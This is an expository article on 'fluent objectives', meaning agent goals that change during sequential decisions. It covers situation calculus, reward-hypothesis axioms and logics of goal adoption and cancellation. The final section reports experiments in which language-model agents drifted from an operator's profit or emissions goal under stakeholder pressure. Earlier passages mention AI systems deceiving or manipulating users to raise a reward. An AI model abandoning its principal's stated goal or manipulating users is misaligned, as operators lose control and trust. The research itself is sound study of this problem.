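# Fluent objectives: how an agent's goals can be revised step by step over a long horizon

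## What is a fluent objective?

A fluent objective is an objective that can change from one step to the next while an agent is acting on it. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Its objective is whatever it uses at a given moment to rank outcomes or courses of action. This could be a goal, a target value, a set of weights, or a utility function (a function that scores whole outcomes or histories). Most mathematical models of choice over time hold the objective fixed, but in ordinary life objectives change too. Patients revise what they want from a treatment halfway through it, and a central bank may change its inflation target.

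In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) describe a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. The cyclist's immediate goal becomes repairing the tyre. In one sense their objective has changed, but they still want to meet their friend, as they did before. We need some vocabulary to distinguish these two senses of "objective".

### Decisions in sequence

The cyclist faces a sequential decision problem, a series of choices in which each affects the circumstances of the next. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, define a state as the description of a system at a given time. The cyclist's state might include the distance left to the café, the condition of the tyre, the time of day and the light. The actions are to ride, to push the bicycle, or to stop and repair it. Each action leads from one state to another,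 sometimes partly by chance, since a patch may hold or fail.

These models usually assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption is not very restrictive, because a modeller can always include more of the past in the state. If the cyclist has promised to phone when running late, the state can include that promise.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. A reward function scores each step, and the sum of these scores, called the return, lets the modeller compare policies. Many models give less weight to the scores of later steps. The horizon is the number of future steps the agent considers.

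For example, suppose the cyclist rides a kilometre in four minutes, pushes a bicycle with a flat tyre a kilometre in twelve, and needs fifteen minutes to patch the tube. Each step lasts a minute, and the reward function subtracts one point for every minute until the friends meet. If the tyre goes flat with three kilometres left, pushing takes 36 minutes, for a return of −36. Repairing and then riding takes 15 + 12 = 27 minutes, for a return of −27, so the cyclist should repair. With one kilometre left, pushing takes 12 minutes and repairing and riding takes 19, so the cyclist should push. The two options take equally long at the distance d where 12d = 15 + 4d, which is 1.875 kilometres. The best policy is therefore to repair a flat tyre when the café is further away than that and to push when it is nearer.

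The agent's choice also depends on its horizon. With three kilometres to go, an agent that looks only ten minutes ahead scores both courses at −10. It has no reason to prefer the repair, because the benefit comes after those ten minutes.

Not every objective is a running score. *Agent Design Space*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a simple goal as a proposition that the agent wants to be true in a final state, such as "Sam has coffee". A doctor's preferences are more complex because the doctor has to weigh suffering, life expectancy, quality of life and cost against one another. The cyclist could have an objective that is either met or not, such as reaching the café by seven, or one that can be met to different degrees, such as keeping the friend waiting as little as possible.

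In all of these calculations, the cyclist's behaviour varied a good deal while the scoring rule stayed the same. The tyre, the distance and the clock are part of the state, but the reward function is not, and nothing that happens on the road can change it.

### The term "fluent"

Isaac Newton used the word "fluent" for a physical quantity that depends on time, and the computer scientist John McCarthy borrowed it for artificial intelligence. In *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963), McCarthy was working towards the Advice Taker, a program that would decide what to do by reasoning from facts about its circumstances. Such a program needs a way to express facts that are true at one time and false at another.

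McCarthy's basic unit is the situation, the complete state of affairs at some instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the theory contains only partial facts about situations. For example, raining(s) means that it is raining in situation s, and time(s) = 1963.7205 gives the date in s as a number. A fluent is any predicate or function that takes a situation as its argument. "Raining" is a propositional fluent, because its value is true or false, and "time" is a fluent with a numerical value. The word "fluent" means only that the value of either expression can vary between situations, and is unrelated to fluency in speech.

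In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes developed the approach into the situation calculus. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe it as the first formalism devoted to reasoning about actions, and note that "fluent" has become the usual name for a state variable, one of the features that together make up a state.

Naming the things that change is easier than stating how they change. A description of an action should cover its effects without listing everything it leaves alone. Ten light bulbs, each on or off, have 1,024 possible configurations, yet flipping one switch affects one bulb, and it would be absurd to describe the flip configuration by configuration. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed a solution that gives each fluent a single rule, a successor state axiom, stating exactly when the fluent will be true after any action.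 If do(x, s) is the situation that results when x happens in situation s, a rule for the cyclist's tyre might be:

flat(do(x, s)) ↔ x = puncture, or (flat(s) and x ≠ repair)

The tyre is flat after an action if and only if the action punctured it, or it was already flat and the action did not repair it. It follows that ringing the bell, turning left and phoning the friend leave the tyre as it was, though the rule mentions none of them. The number of such rules grows roughly with the number of fluents, whereas listing every non-effect would take closer to the number of fluents multiplied by the number of actions.

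McCarthy's memo also includes goals, but they stay fixed. In one example, a monkey is in a room with a box, and bananas hang from the ceiling out of reach. McCarthy derives from a handful of axioms that the monkey can eventually have the bananas by moving the box, climbing it and reaching up. "The monkey has the bananas" is a fluent, false at the start and true at the end. But McCarthy makes it the goal when posing the problem, and no event in the room can change that. Ordinary planning likewise lets "the cyclist is at the café" change while holding "the cyclist wants to be at the café" fixed.

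### An objective with an update rule

A fluent objective lets the latter change as well. The objective becomes one more state variable, with a rule of its own:

o′ = f(o, s, a, s′, m)

Here o is the present objective and o′ the next one; s is the rest of the present state, a the action the agent takes, s′ the rest of the new state, and m any message that arrives along the way. The function f is the update rule. A fixed objective is the special case in which f always returns o. Since the best action depends on both s and o, a policy has to take both into account. An interim objective is the objective in force at any step before the end.

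Each input to f can matter. The present objective matters because, as with the tyre, it persists by default, so the cyclist still wants to reach the café unless something intervenes. The new state can start an objective, as the flat tyre does, or end one, as in Lange and Kording's example of a hungry person who looks for food and, once fed, turns to other things. Comparing the new state with the old lets the rule respond to a change in something, such as a sudden loss of light, as well as to its current level. The agent's own action matters because people acquire aims through what they do. A cyclist who promises over the phone to bring a cake now has to find one. Messages cover what other people request, correct or call off. In *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020) say that agents built around goals typically need to revise them because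 of external changes in their situation.

The definition is deliberately minimal. The agent need not know its own update rule f, approve of it or be able to predict it. A designer may have written f into a machine, or f may describe how a person's wishes tend to change over twenty years. A revision also need not be an improvement.

The phrase "fluent objective" is rare and doesn't name a school or method. No earlier author seems to have defined it, but logicians have come close to the idea. *Goal Change* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2005) represents an agent's goals with a fluent that requests and cancellations change. *Handling Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2009) gives each prioritised goal its own fluent. Michael Thielscher's delivery robot example, reproduced in *Advancing Behavior Engineering* (2021), is simpler still.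 It treats a pending request to carry an object between two rooms as a fluent, just like the robot's location.

### Four kinds of revision

An update rule can produce revisions of very different depth. A useful test is whether the old and new objectives rank two fully described outcomes the same way.

**Change of means.** The cyclist stops to repair the tyre and, for the next quarter of an hour, has the interim objective of getting the tube to hold air. The ranking of whole outcomes has not changed. Meeting the friend sooner is still better than meeting the friend later, and the repair matters only because it brings the meeting forward. If the friend rang to cancel, the cyclist would no longer need to hurry. The revision still has practical consequences. Lange and Kording point out that a cyclist planning a route can treat the bicycle simply as a way of getting about, to compare with the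 bus, whereas a cyclist mending a tyre has to know how the bicycle works. A subgoal also needs a rule for ending it. A cyclist who has fixed the tube and then starts cleaning the chain while the friend waits is still working on the bicycle after the repair has served its purpose.

In a **change of estimate**, an agent corrects its idea of what its end requires. The friend sends a message saying they meant the other café, by the station. The cyclist, who preferred arriving at the first café, now prefers arriving at the second. This is a reversal only if the outcomes are described without saying where the friend is sitting. Once each outcome includes that, the old and new objectives agree, because the cyclist wanted the friend's company all along and had a false belief about where to find it. It would also be a change of estimate if the cyclist learned that the friend had brought a book and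 did not mind waiting.

**Change of priorities.** It is getting dark, and safety now matters more to the cyclist than punctuality. The cyclist cared about both from the start, so only their relative weight has changed. Suppose the main road takes 12 minutes and a quiet path takes 20, and the cyclist subtracts one point for each minute of travel plus w points for each minute among cars. The main road then scores −12 − 12w and the path scores −20. At w = 0.5 the main road wins, −18 to −20, and at w = 1 the path wins, −20 to −24. The two objectives rank these rides differently, but a ride that is both shorter than another and spends less time among cars scores higher under both.

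Darkness might instead have raised only the cyclist's estimate of the chance of a crash. If a crash still mattered as much as it did at noon, then no weight changed, and the cyclist only chose a better way to reach the same goals. An onlooker could not easily tell the difference, since the cyclist takes the quiet path in both cases.

**Change of standard.** While waiting for the glue to dry, the cyclist finds that the friendship no longer matters to them. They have learned nothing new about the friend, who has done nothing wrong. The meeting was the point of the ride, so the cyclist turns round and goes home. Describing the goal more fully does not help here, because the cyclist who set out and the cyclist who turned back can agree on every fact about the evening and still disagree about whether it went well. Even arriving early and safely at the right café would have no value for the cyclist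 who turned back. Some economists and philosophers doubt that such changes ever happen, and suspect that new information explains each apparent case. If they do happen, they are the hardest revisions to assess, because the agent has replaced the standard anyone would have used to assess them.

### Judging the ride

Each kind of revision leaves open a question about the final outcome, which here means the whole course of events, up to and including the end state.

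Suppose the cyclist mends the tyre quickly and well, but arrives to find that the friend has given up and left. Does the successful repair have any value of its own, or does a means take all its value from the end it served? Suppose instead that the friend's message never came through, and the cyclist reached the wrong café on time. Should we judge success by the objective as the cyclist understood it, or by what the cyclist really wanted?

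The cyclist took the quiet path and arrived unhurt, eight minutes later than the main road would have allowed. That ride was worse than the alternative under the afternoon's weights but better under the evening's. Which weights should be used to judge a journey that began under one set and ended under the other?

After going home, the cyclist is content with the evening, but when setting out would have called it a failure. A human or machine assistant that had promised to help would have to decide which of these judgments to work towards, because the reward function it was serving changed with the person.

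## When is a changing objective really a fixed one in another form?

Someone who knows the rule by which an objective changes can often write an equivalent fixed objective. They do this by treating the changing part as one more fact about the situation and scoring whole histories of what happened and what the agent did. This works for much of what people ordinarily call changing their goals, but sometimes it requires a further choice that the mathematics does not determine.

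### Moving the objective into the state

Suppose a writer has six hours at home and spends each one either eating a meal or writing a page. The writer starts hungry. A meal ends the hunger, and two hours of writing bring it back. While hungry, the writer wants only food, so a meal scores 1 and a page scores 0. Once fed, the writer wants only to write, and the scores are reversed. This is a fluent objective with two values and an update rule that responds to meals and hours of writing.

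To turn it into a fixed objective, we add the current objective to the state, along with the hours since the last meal. We then replace the two reward functions with one that looks up the objective in the state:

R(wants food, meal) = 1; R(wants to write, page) = 1; R = 0 in every other case.

This function is the same at every hour. The writer's hunger is now a fact, like the cyclist's flat tyre, that changes the best action without changing the scoring rule. The best schedule is to eat, write, write, eat, write and write, which scores 6. A writer who did whatever they wanted most at each hour would follow the same schedule.

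Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a standard device for this. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. Events such as a finished meal change the automaton's internal state, which determines the reward. Once the agent's state includes the automaton's state, it contains everything relevant to the task, a result that *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) relies on. A finite automaton can track whether the writer has worked for zero, one or two hours since eating, but it cannot keep a count that grows without limit.

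A more general method is to keep the entire history in the state. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove that this always works once someone has chosen a utility function U over complete histories. Their construction gives no reward until the last step and then pays out U. A policy is best in the new problem exactly when it is best according to U in the old one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, spread the same total over the steps. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward for t is

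r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with t added. When we sum these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one.

Adding up the scores of the moment is only one choice of U, and it does not always preserve the agent's behaviour. Suppose a meal eaten when hungry scores 5, and the writer can also run for an hour, which scores 0 but brings the hunger straight back. A writer who follows the objective of the moment never runs, because running produces no pages, and so keeps to the old schedule and scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 14. An agent that maximises the fixed sum will replace the last two pages with a run and a third meal, for 5 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 0 + 5 = 17. This agent has a reason to make itself hungry, which the original writer never had. If U counted only pages, the best plan would be to write for all six hours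 without eating.

### Which goals fit a sum of rewards?

An agent with limited memory cannot store its whole history, so it is much more convenient if the reward for each step depends on that step alone. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. To find exactly when this is true, Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a suitable step-by-step reward exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

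Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare breaks this axiom. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring a walk to a meal, a meal to a page, and a page to a walk. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. A writer who would not accept even the slightest risk of starvation for an extra page breaks continuity.

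The remaining condition, independence, requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, not reverse the preference between them. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Goals with limits attached can violate this condition, even though it sounds harmless.

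Suppose the writer wants as many pages as possible, but accepts only plans whose expected number of meals is at least one. An ordinary day gives three pages and one meal. A fast gives six pages but no meals, which fails the requirement, so the writer prefers the ordinary day. Now suppose there is an even chance that a friend will bring a feast, and that the day will then give two pages and two meals whatever the writer had planned. Planning an ordinary day gives 2.5 pages and 1.5 meals on average, and planning a fast gives 4 pages and 1 meal. Both plans now meet the requirement, so the writer prefers the fast because it gives more pages. Adding the same chance of a feast to both options has reversed the preference.

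These four axioms guarantee a utility function over histories, but its step-by-step rewards may still depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it says that for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting the same step in front of two continuations can shrink or remove the difference between them, but cannot enlarge or reverse it. It follows that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the utility of the rest, discounted by γ(t).

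The hungry writer's preferences break this axiom if the history records only meals and pages. At the start of the day, "meal" scores 1 and "page" scores 0. If a meal is added before each, "meal, meal" scores 1 and "meal, page" scores 2. The order has flipped, so γ would have to be −1. Recording at each step whether the writer was hungry fixes this by moving the changing objective into the state. "Page while fed" then beats "meal while fed" by one point whatever came before, and the axiom holds with γ = 1.

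*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any step-by-step reward over a given set of states. In one such task, the agent must take opposite actions in two states, but it does not matter which action it takes in which state. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the temporal axiom and note that the same repair, a richer state, resolves it.

A richer state does not help the writer who needs an expected meal, because that requirement depends on what might have happened as well as what did. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues state a further condition, sequential consistency, which says that the ranking of ways to continue after an event should be the same whether the event has already happened or is only possible. The writer violates this condition. Before knowing about the friend, the writer plans to fast if nobody comes, but when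 nobody comes, the fast offers no meals and the writer switches to the ordinary day. Independence implies sequential consistency, so anyone who rejects sequential consistency must also reject independence, but Bowling and colleagues find sequential consistency much harder to give up. They relate it to inconsistency over time, in which people reverse their plans as a date approaches.

### Testing the reduction on four kinds of revision

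Changes of means are the easiest to reduce to a fixed objective. The cyclist's subgoal of mending the tyre needs no score of its own, because the repair already counts through its effect on the meeting. A modeller who wants to reward progress on a subgoal has to take care. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a marathon runner who tries to beat the previous day's time to stay motivated. If each improvement earns a point and nothing else counts, the runner does best by alternating slow days with fast ones. Deducting a corresponding amount for each slower day removes this incentive. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved the general rule in 1999: a bonus for progress leaves the best policy unchanged when it equals the change in some function's value over the step. Such bonuses cancel along a history, much as the step-by-step utilities do.

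A change of estimate can also be rewritten as a fixed objective, provided that the state includes the agent's beliefs and the utility function scores fully described outcomes. The cyclist's fixed goal was to be wherever the friend was. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change of belief should count as a change of reward, and they have the same doubt about a person who doesn't want breakfast just after eating it. But they also point out that separating beliefs from preferences requires a decision. For example, the designer of an AI system that serves a user might score outcomes by correct beliefs instead of the user's actual ones, so that the system cannot raise its score by deceiving the user.

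A change of priorities can be written as a fixed objective whose weights depend on the state. Suppose the cyclist decides before setting out that each minute among cars loses an extra half point in daylight and an extra full point after dark. If darkness falls halfway through the twelve-minute ride on the main road, the ride scores −12 − 3 − 6 = −21. The twenty-minute path scores −20, so it is slightly better. The cyclist doesn't have to use one set of weights for the whole journey, because the rule accepted at the start determines when each set applies.

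Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that a richer state can absorb weights that vary with context. But they argue that biological drives resist the reduction because an animal's temperature or blood chemistry has lethal limits, so a drive acts more like a requirement to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Such requirements can break independence, as with the writer's expected meal, and can also make it best to act at random. If the writer could choose a feast at will, tossing a coin between a fast and a feast would give an average of four pages and one meal, a page more than the ordinary day. An agent that maximises an expected sum of rewards never needs to randomise in this way.

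This argument depends on stating the limit as an average or a probability. An animal that starves today gains nothing from the meal it would have had if the coin had landed the other way. A utility function can give every history ending in starvation a very low score without breaking any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Hamidi and Deacon's case is stronger for an animal that keeps its overall risk of death below a set limit than for one that simply avoids dying.

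A change of standard is different because adding "no longer cares about the friendship" to the cyclist's state is easy but doesn't settle whether going home counts as a success. One utility function could score the whole evening by the standard the cyclist started with, another by the standard the cyclist ended with, and a third could score each minute by the standard in force at the time. All three are fixed functions over histories, and the construction by Carroll and colleagues works equally well for each. They say explicitly that it does not help decide which to use, and they compare eight possibilities.

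They also doubt that a problem's formal description could settle the matter. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist, who then approves of the change. In another, it can nudge a tired user into exercising, who is then glad of it. The two problems can have the same mathematical structure, yet many people would object to the influence in the first case and welcome it in the second.

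The hungry writer's case is much simpler because the writer can accept the rule at any time of day. Even when hungry, the writer expects to want to write after lunch and doesn't object to that. The cyclist who set out for the café, however, had not accepted any rule under which the meeting would stop mattering.

### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Because U can be any function of the history, the reduction may seem to prove too much. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, recounts a well-known objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises the utility function that gives 1 for whatever the creature in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else. By the same reasoning, the cyclist who went home had one constant goal all along, which was to set out, get a flat tyre and turn round.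 If that counts as having a fixed objective, then every fluent objective is a fixed one, but calling it fixed doesn't help us predict what any agent will do.

Grace replies that such a function fits only a creature's outward behaviour, and the creature may also have conflicting internal preferences. For example, an assistant program might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accept a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer can always invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. But if the program actually prefers the user to have more money, it is now spending $6 on a membership that is no better than the $5 one. The program or its designer has a reason to fix this, and the fix will change what the program does next. Such pressures make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Grace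 admits that nobody knows how strong they are, and that humans have remained inconsistent despite them.

Another reply is to count a utility function only to the extent that it predicts what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They take the policies that pursue a given utility function with varying degrees of skill but are otherwise as random as possible, and find the one that best predicts the agent's choices. The score is how much better this policy predicts those choices than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It scores 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. To keep the twitching creature from getting the maximum score, MacDermott and colleagues can leave the agent's own actions out of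 the utility function. They mention penalizing complicated functions as an alternative.

For the writer's original schedule of two meals and four pages, a utility function that counts only pages scores about 0.06 an hour on this measure. It can predict that writing will be more common than eating, but not when each will happen. The function that takes hunger into account predicts every choice and scores 0.69 an hour, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Unlike a list of yesterday's six actions, it also extends to new cases, predicting that a writer who has already had breakfast with a friend will go straight to the desk.

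MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure's result depends on which variables the observer includes and on the situations in which the observer sees the agent. A low score may mean only that the observer left out what the agent cares about. The measure is least useful when an agent's standard changes only once in its lifetime. A function that switches at the right date fits that agent's behavior perfectly, and there is no second change to test it on.

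### Criticism of the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues established what the reward hypothesis requires, but not whether people's goals ought to meet those requirements. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among three assumptions that their field too often takes for granted. They advise recognising what a reward function excludes and staying open to other ways of describing goals, rather than rejecting the hypothesis. For example, a walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common measure, yet the completeness requirement means an agent must be able to compare them.

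They also object that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. Suppose a person scores a gamble by its average payoff minus three times its variance, a measure of how widely the payoffs spread. This person prefers a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 1. But a coin toss for 2 or nothing scores 1 − 3 = −2, and a coin toss for 1 or nothing scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the person prefers the toss with the smaller prize. No expected sum of rewards can represent these preferences. This may not count against the axiom, though. The person rejects a toss that pays at least as much whichever way the coin lands, and a defender of independence could reasonably call that a mistake.

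In their response to *Three Dogmas*, Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem but argue that completeness fails for evolution, which produces organisms in separate niches that no single scale can rank. This has little bearing on an agent that must choose between a meal and a page, since evolution, as they acknowledge, has no purposes. They also ask where rewards come from, which is more relevant here. Engineers supply a machine's reward function. Physiologists can trace an animal's rewards to set points such as a normal body temperature, and biologists can trace those set points to evolution. An objective that stays fixed for an animal's whole life may therefore be the product of a process that changes objectives over many generations.

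In their 2026 paper, Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's form from its meaning. They treat a reward function as a way of writing a goal down, and the resulting ranking of policies as the goal's meaning. Doubling every reward changes the form but not the meaning. They list several languages that can express goals that ordinary step-by-step rewards cannot, including constraints, strict orders of priority, and temporal logic, which can specify that one thing must happen before another. Ordinary rewards, though, are easy to compute with. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms goals in general should satisfy. By their distinction, the hungry writer's pair of objectives and the single function that accounts for hunger can be two notations for the same preferences, and a modeller can use whichever is more convenient.

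## When should an agent adopt, keep or drop a goal?

An update rule can be any function, including one that manages goals badly. A diary program that accepts every request will soon double-book its owner, and a program that drops a goal whenever something new comes up may never finish anything. Logicians have devised rules that avoid both faults and have proved how an agent following them behaves. Language models receive their goals as ordinary text, and there are no such proofs for them, so researchers have to test them in situations where a goal should change or stay the same.

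### A rule for requests and cancellations

In their 2005 paper, Shapiro and colleagues represent what an agent wants with a relation W. W(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent regards s′ as a situation in which it has everything it wants. If the agent wants to be a millionaire, it is a millionaire in every such s′, though s′ may be decades away. A situation in this logic includes the sequence of actions that led to it, so a goal can concern how the agent gets from the present to s′ as well as what is true in s′.

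W does not depend on what the agent knows. A second relation, K, picks out the situations the agent thinks it might be in now. The agent has the goal ψ if ψ is true on every path from a K situation to a W situation.

W is a fluent, and its successor state axiom has the same shape as the rule for the flat tyre:

W(s′, do(a, s)) ↔ W⁺(a, s′, s) or (W(s′, s) and not W⁻(a, s′, s))

After action a, the agent wants path s′ if the action restored s′ (W⁺), or if the agent already wanted s′ and the action did not remove it (W⁻). Only requests remove paths, and only cancellations restore them. A request for ψ removes every path on which ψ is false, unless the agent already has the goal that ψ be false, in which case it refuses the request and W does not change. Only the original requester can cancel a request. Cancelling it restores the paths it removed, except any that a later request also ruled out.

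Suppose a program manages the cyclist's diary. At six o'clock on Thursday evening, the cyclist will be at a budget meeting, at the café or at home, and will or will not have bought a cake. The program starts with no preference among these six outcomes.

| Event | Futures the program wants afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | All six |
| The meeting's organiser requests the meeting | Meeting with cake; meeting without cake |
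| The cyclist requests the café | No change |
| The cyclist requests a cake | Meeting with cake |
| The organiser cancels | Meeting with cake; café with cake; home with cake |

The program refuses the request for the café because the cyclist is at the meeting in every future that still fits its goal. When the organiser cancels the meeting, the program restores all six futures and repeats the later removals. The request for a cake removed three futures, and the refused request for the café removed none. The program's goal now requires a cake but doesn't specify where the cyclist is at six.

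Shapiro and colleagues prove three results about this rule. The first, on adoption, is that after a request for ψ, the agent has the goal ψ, provided it did not already have the goal that ψ be false. The second, on persistence, is that the agent keeps a goal after any action other than a cancellation, as long as it knows that the action doesn't turn the goal from true to false. For example, an agent that wants a cake by six still wants it after a phone call, but an agent that wants its next action to be making coffee loses that goal if it does something else.

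The third result is that if ψ is all that the agent wants, and someone requests ψ′ and later cancels the request, the agent goes back to wanting only ψ. The proof assumes that the requester asked for ψ′ only once, that no other requests or cancellations came in between, and that no action affects ψ. Shapiro and colleagues define "all that the agent wants" as a formula that is true on all the paths the agent wants and on no others. They need this stricter notion because, by the definition of a goal, an agent that wants to be holding a defused bomb also has the goal of holding a bomb, even though holding just any bomb isn't enough.

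The diary example shows why the assumption about other requests matters. Shapiro and colleagues describe a cancellation as working out what W would have been if the request had never happened. If the organiser had never asked, the program would have accepted the café. But under their definition a refused request stays refused, so the cyclist ends up with neither appointment. The same could happen in their own example, a meeting scheduler, where an organiser asks every participant's program to reserve a time and cancels with all of them if one declines. A participant whose program had turned down another meeting to keep that time free could lose both.

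A more obvious fault is that the organiser's request took priority over the cyclist's because it came first, even though the cyclist owns the program. The cyclist also cannot cancel the organiser's request. Shapiro and colleagues agree that the owner's request should take priority in such a case, but leave fixing this to future work.

### Goals that come back

Shapiro and Brewka make that repair in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* while solving a different problem. Under the 2005 rule, an agent keeps a goal even after learning that it is impossible. No path then runs from a situation the agent thinks it might be in to one that it wants. Because any statement is trivially true of all the paths in an empty set, the agent counts as wanting everything, including contradictions.

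Shapiro and Brewka's agent keeps a record of every request that nobody has cancelled, and recomputes its goals from that record. It goes through the requests in order of priority and accepts each one compatible with its beliefs and with the requests already accepted. The order can reflect who made a request or how urgent it is. If the diary program ranks its owner above meeting organisers, it accepts the café request and leaves the meeting request on record. If it then reads that the café is closed on Thursday, it drops the café goal and accepts the meeting request. If the notice turns out to be a year old, it adopts the café goal again.

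Earlier theories also had agents drop impossible goals, but Shapiro and Brewka knew of none in which an agent could readopt one after learning that it was possible after all. They also check whether goals can be achieved together, since the cyclist might be able to reach either the bakery or the café before six, but not both. They prove that the resulting goals never contradict one another, and that an agent never has the goal of achieving something it believes impossible.

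When two requests have equal priority, the agent may choose either. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, object that the choice could flip from one moment to the next although nothing relevant had happened. They put all goals in a strict order, with one goal at each level. The agent works down the levels and makes each goal active if it is compatible with what the agent knows and with the active goals above it. Other goals become inactive but stay on the list until the agent explicitly drops them.

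In their example, a woman has three goals, in order of priority: to always be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and to always be happy. She knows that the PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so she pursues wealth and happiness. When she goes bankrupt, permanent wealth becomes impossible, so the PhD becomes active and happiness, which ranks below it, becomes inactive.

She has stopped pursuing happiness, although it is as attainable as before and she never decided to drop it. Her list of goals and their order have not changed, though an onlooker might think her values had. Only her knowledge of what is possible has changed, so this is a change of estimate. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that the model is idealised. Its agent reconsiders everything at every step, whereas the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people keep to their intentions partly to avoid the effort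 of reconsidering them.

The agent can also change the list itself. It adopts a goal by inserting it at a chosen level and moving the goals below it down by one, and it drops a goal by emptying its level. These are the deeper revisions, but the logic includes no reasons for making them.

### Dropping the means and keeping the end

Many goals exist only for the sake of other goals. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe an agent that wants to quench its thirst and sets out to buy a can of soda. The shop has run out of soda but has bottled water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents, may give up on quenching its thirst. One written in the more persistent language CANPLAN may wait in the shop until someone delivers more soda. Sardina and Padgham want the agent to drop the goal of buying soda, keep the goal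 of quenching its thirst, and buy the water.

They revise CANPLAN so that an agent drops a blocked plan only when it has another plan ready to run. If the shop had nothing else to drink, the agent would wait for the soda. The language also separates a goal from the program that pursues it. A programmer specifies a success condition, a procedure and a failure condition. If the agent is still thirsty when the procedure finishes, it tries again. If someone hands it a glass of water on the way to the shop, it stops, because the success condition is already true.

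Sardina and Padgham distinguish three degrees of commitment. Suppose the cyclist is looking for a cake to take to the friend. A blindly committed cyclist keeps looking even after every bakery has closed. A single-minded cyclist gives up once the bakeries have closed, but would keep looking if the friend cancelled while a cake was still available. An open-minded cyclist also gives up when the friend cancels, because the reason for the cake is gone. To make an agent drop subgoals in this way, Khan and Lespérance suggest storing each subgoal together with its parent, as in "buy a cake and meet the friend". Dropping a goal removes every goal on the agent's list that implies it, so dropping the meeting also removes the cake.

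### Do language models keep a goal that nobody has changed?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act, for example by clicking links or placing orders. Its operator usually states its goal in a system prompt, a text placed before the rest of the conversation. Researchers have no relation W to inspect, so they infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. They have studied two faults. An agent may abandon a goal without being told to, which researchers call goal drift, or it may keep pursuing a goal after someone entitled to change it has done so.

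Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI. Each managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Some stocks suited one goal and the rest suited the other, so money invested for one goal was not available for the other. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of competitors doing better. None of these messages told it to change its goal. If it departed from the goal anyway, it received articles praising the new strategy.

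The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that went into the right stocks fell below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the competing one.

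The more capable models did worse with the plain prompt in the profit version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, and the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked better when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, honest and harmless, for instance by describing pension funds in need. So it is unclear whether these agents lost their goal or judged that their employer would want them to listen to stakeholders. A clearer prompt had a large effect, which suggests that much of the drift came from that judgment about the employer.

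In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strongly worded prompt, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

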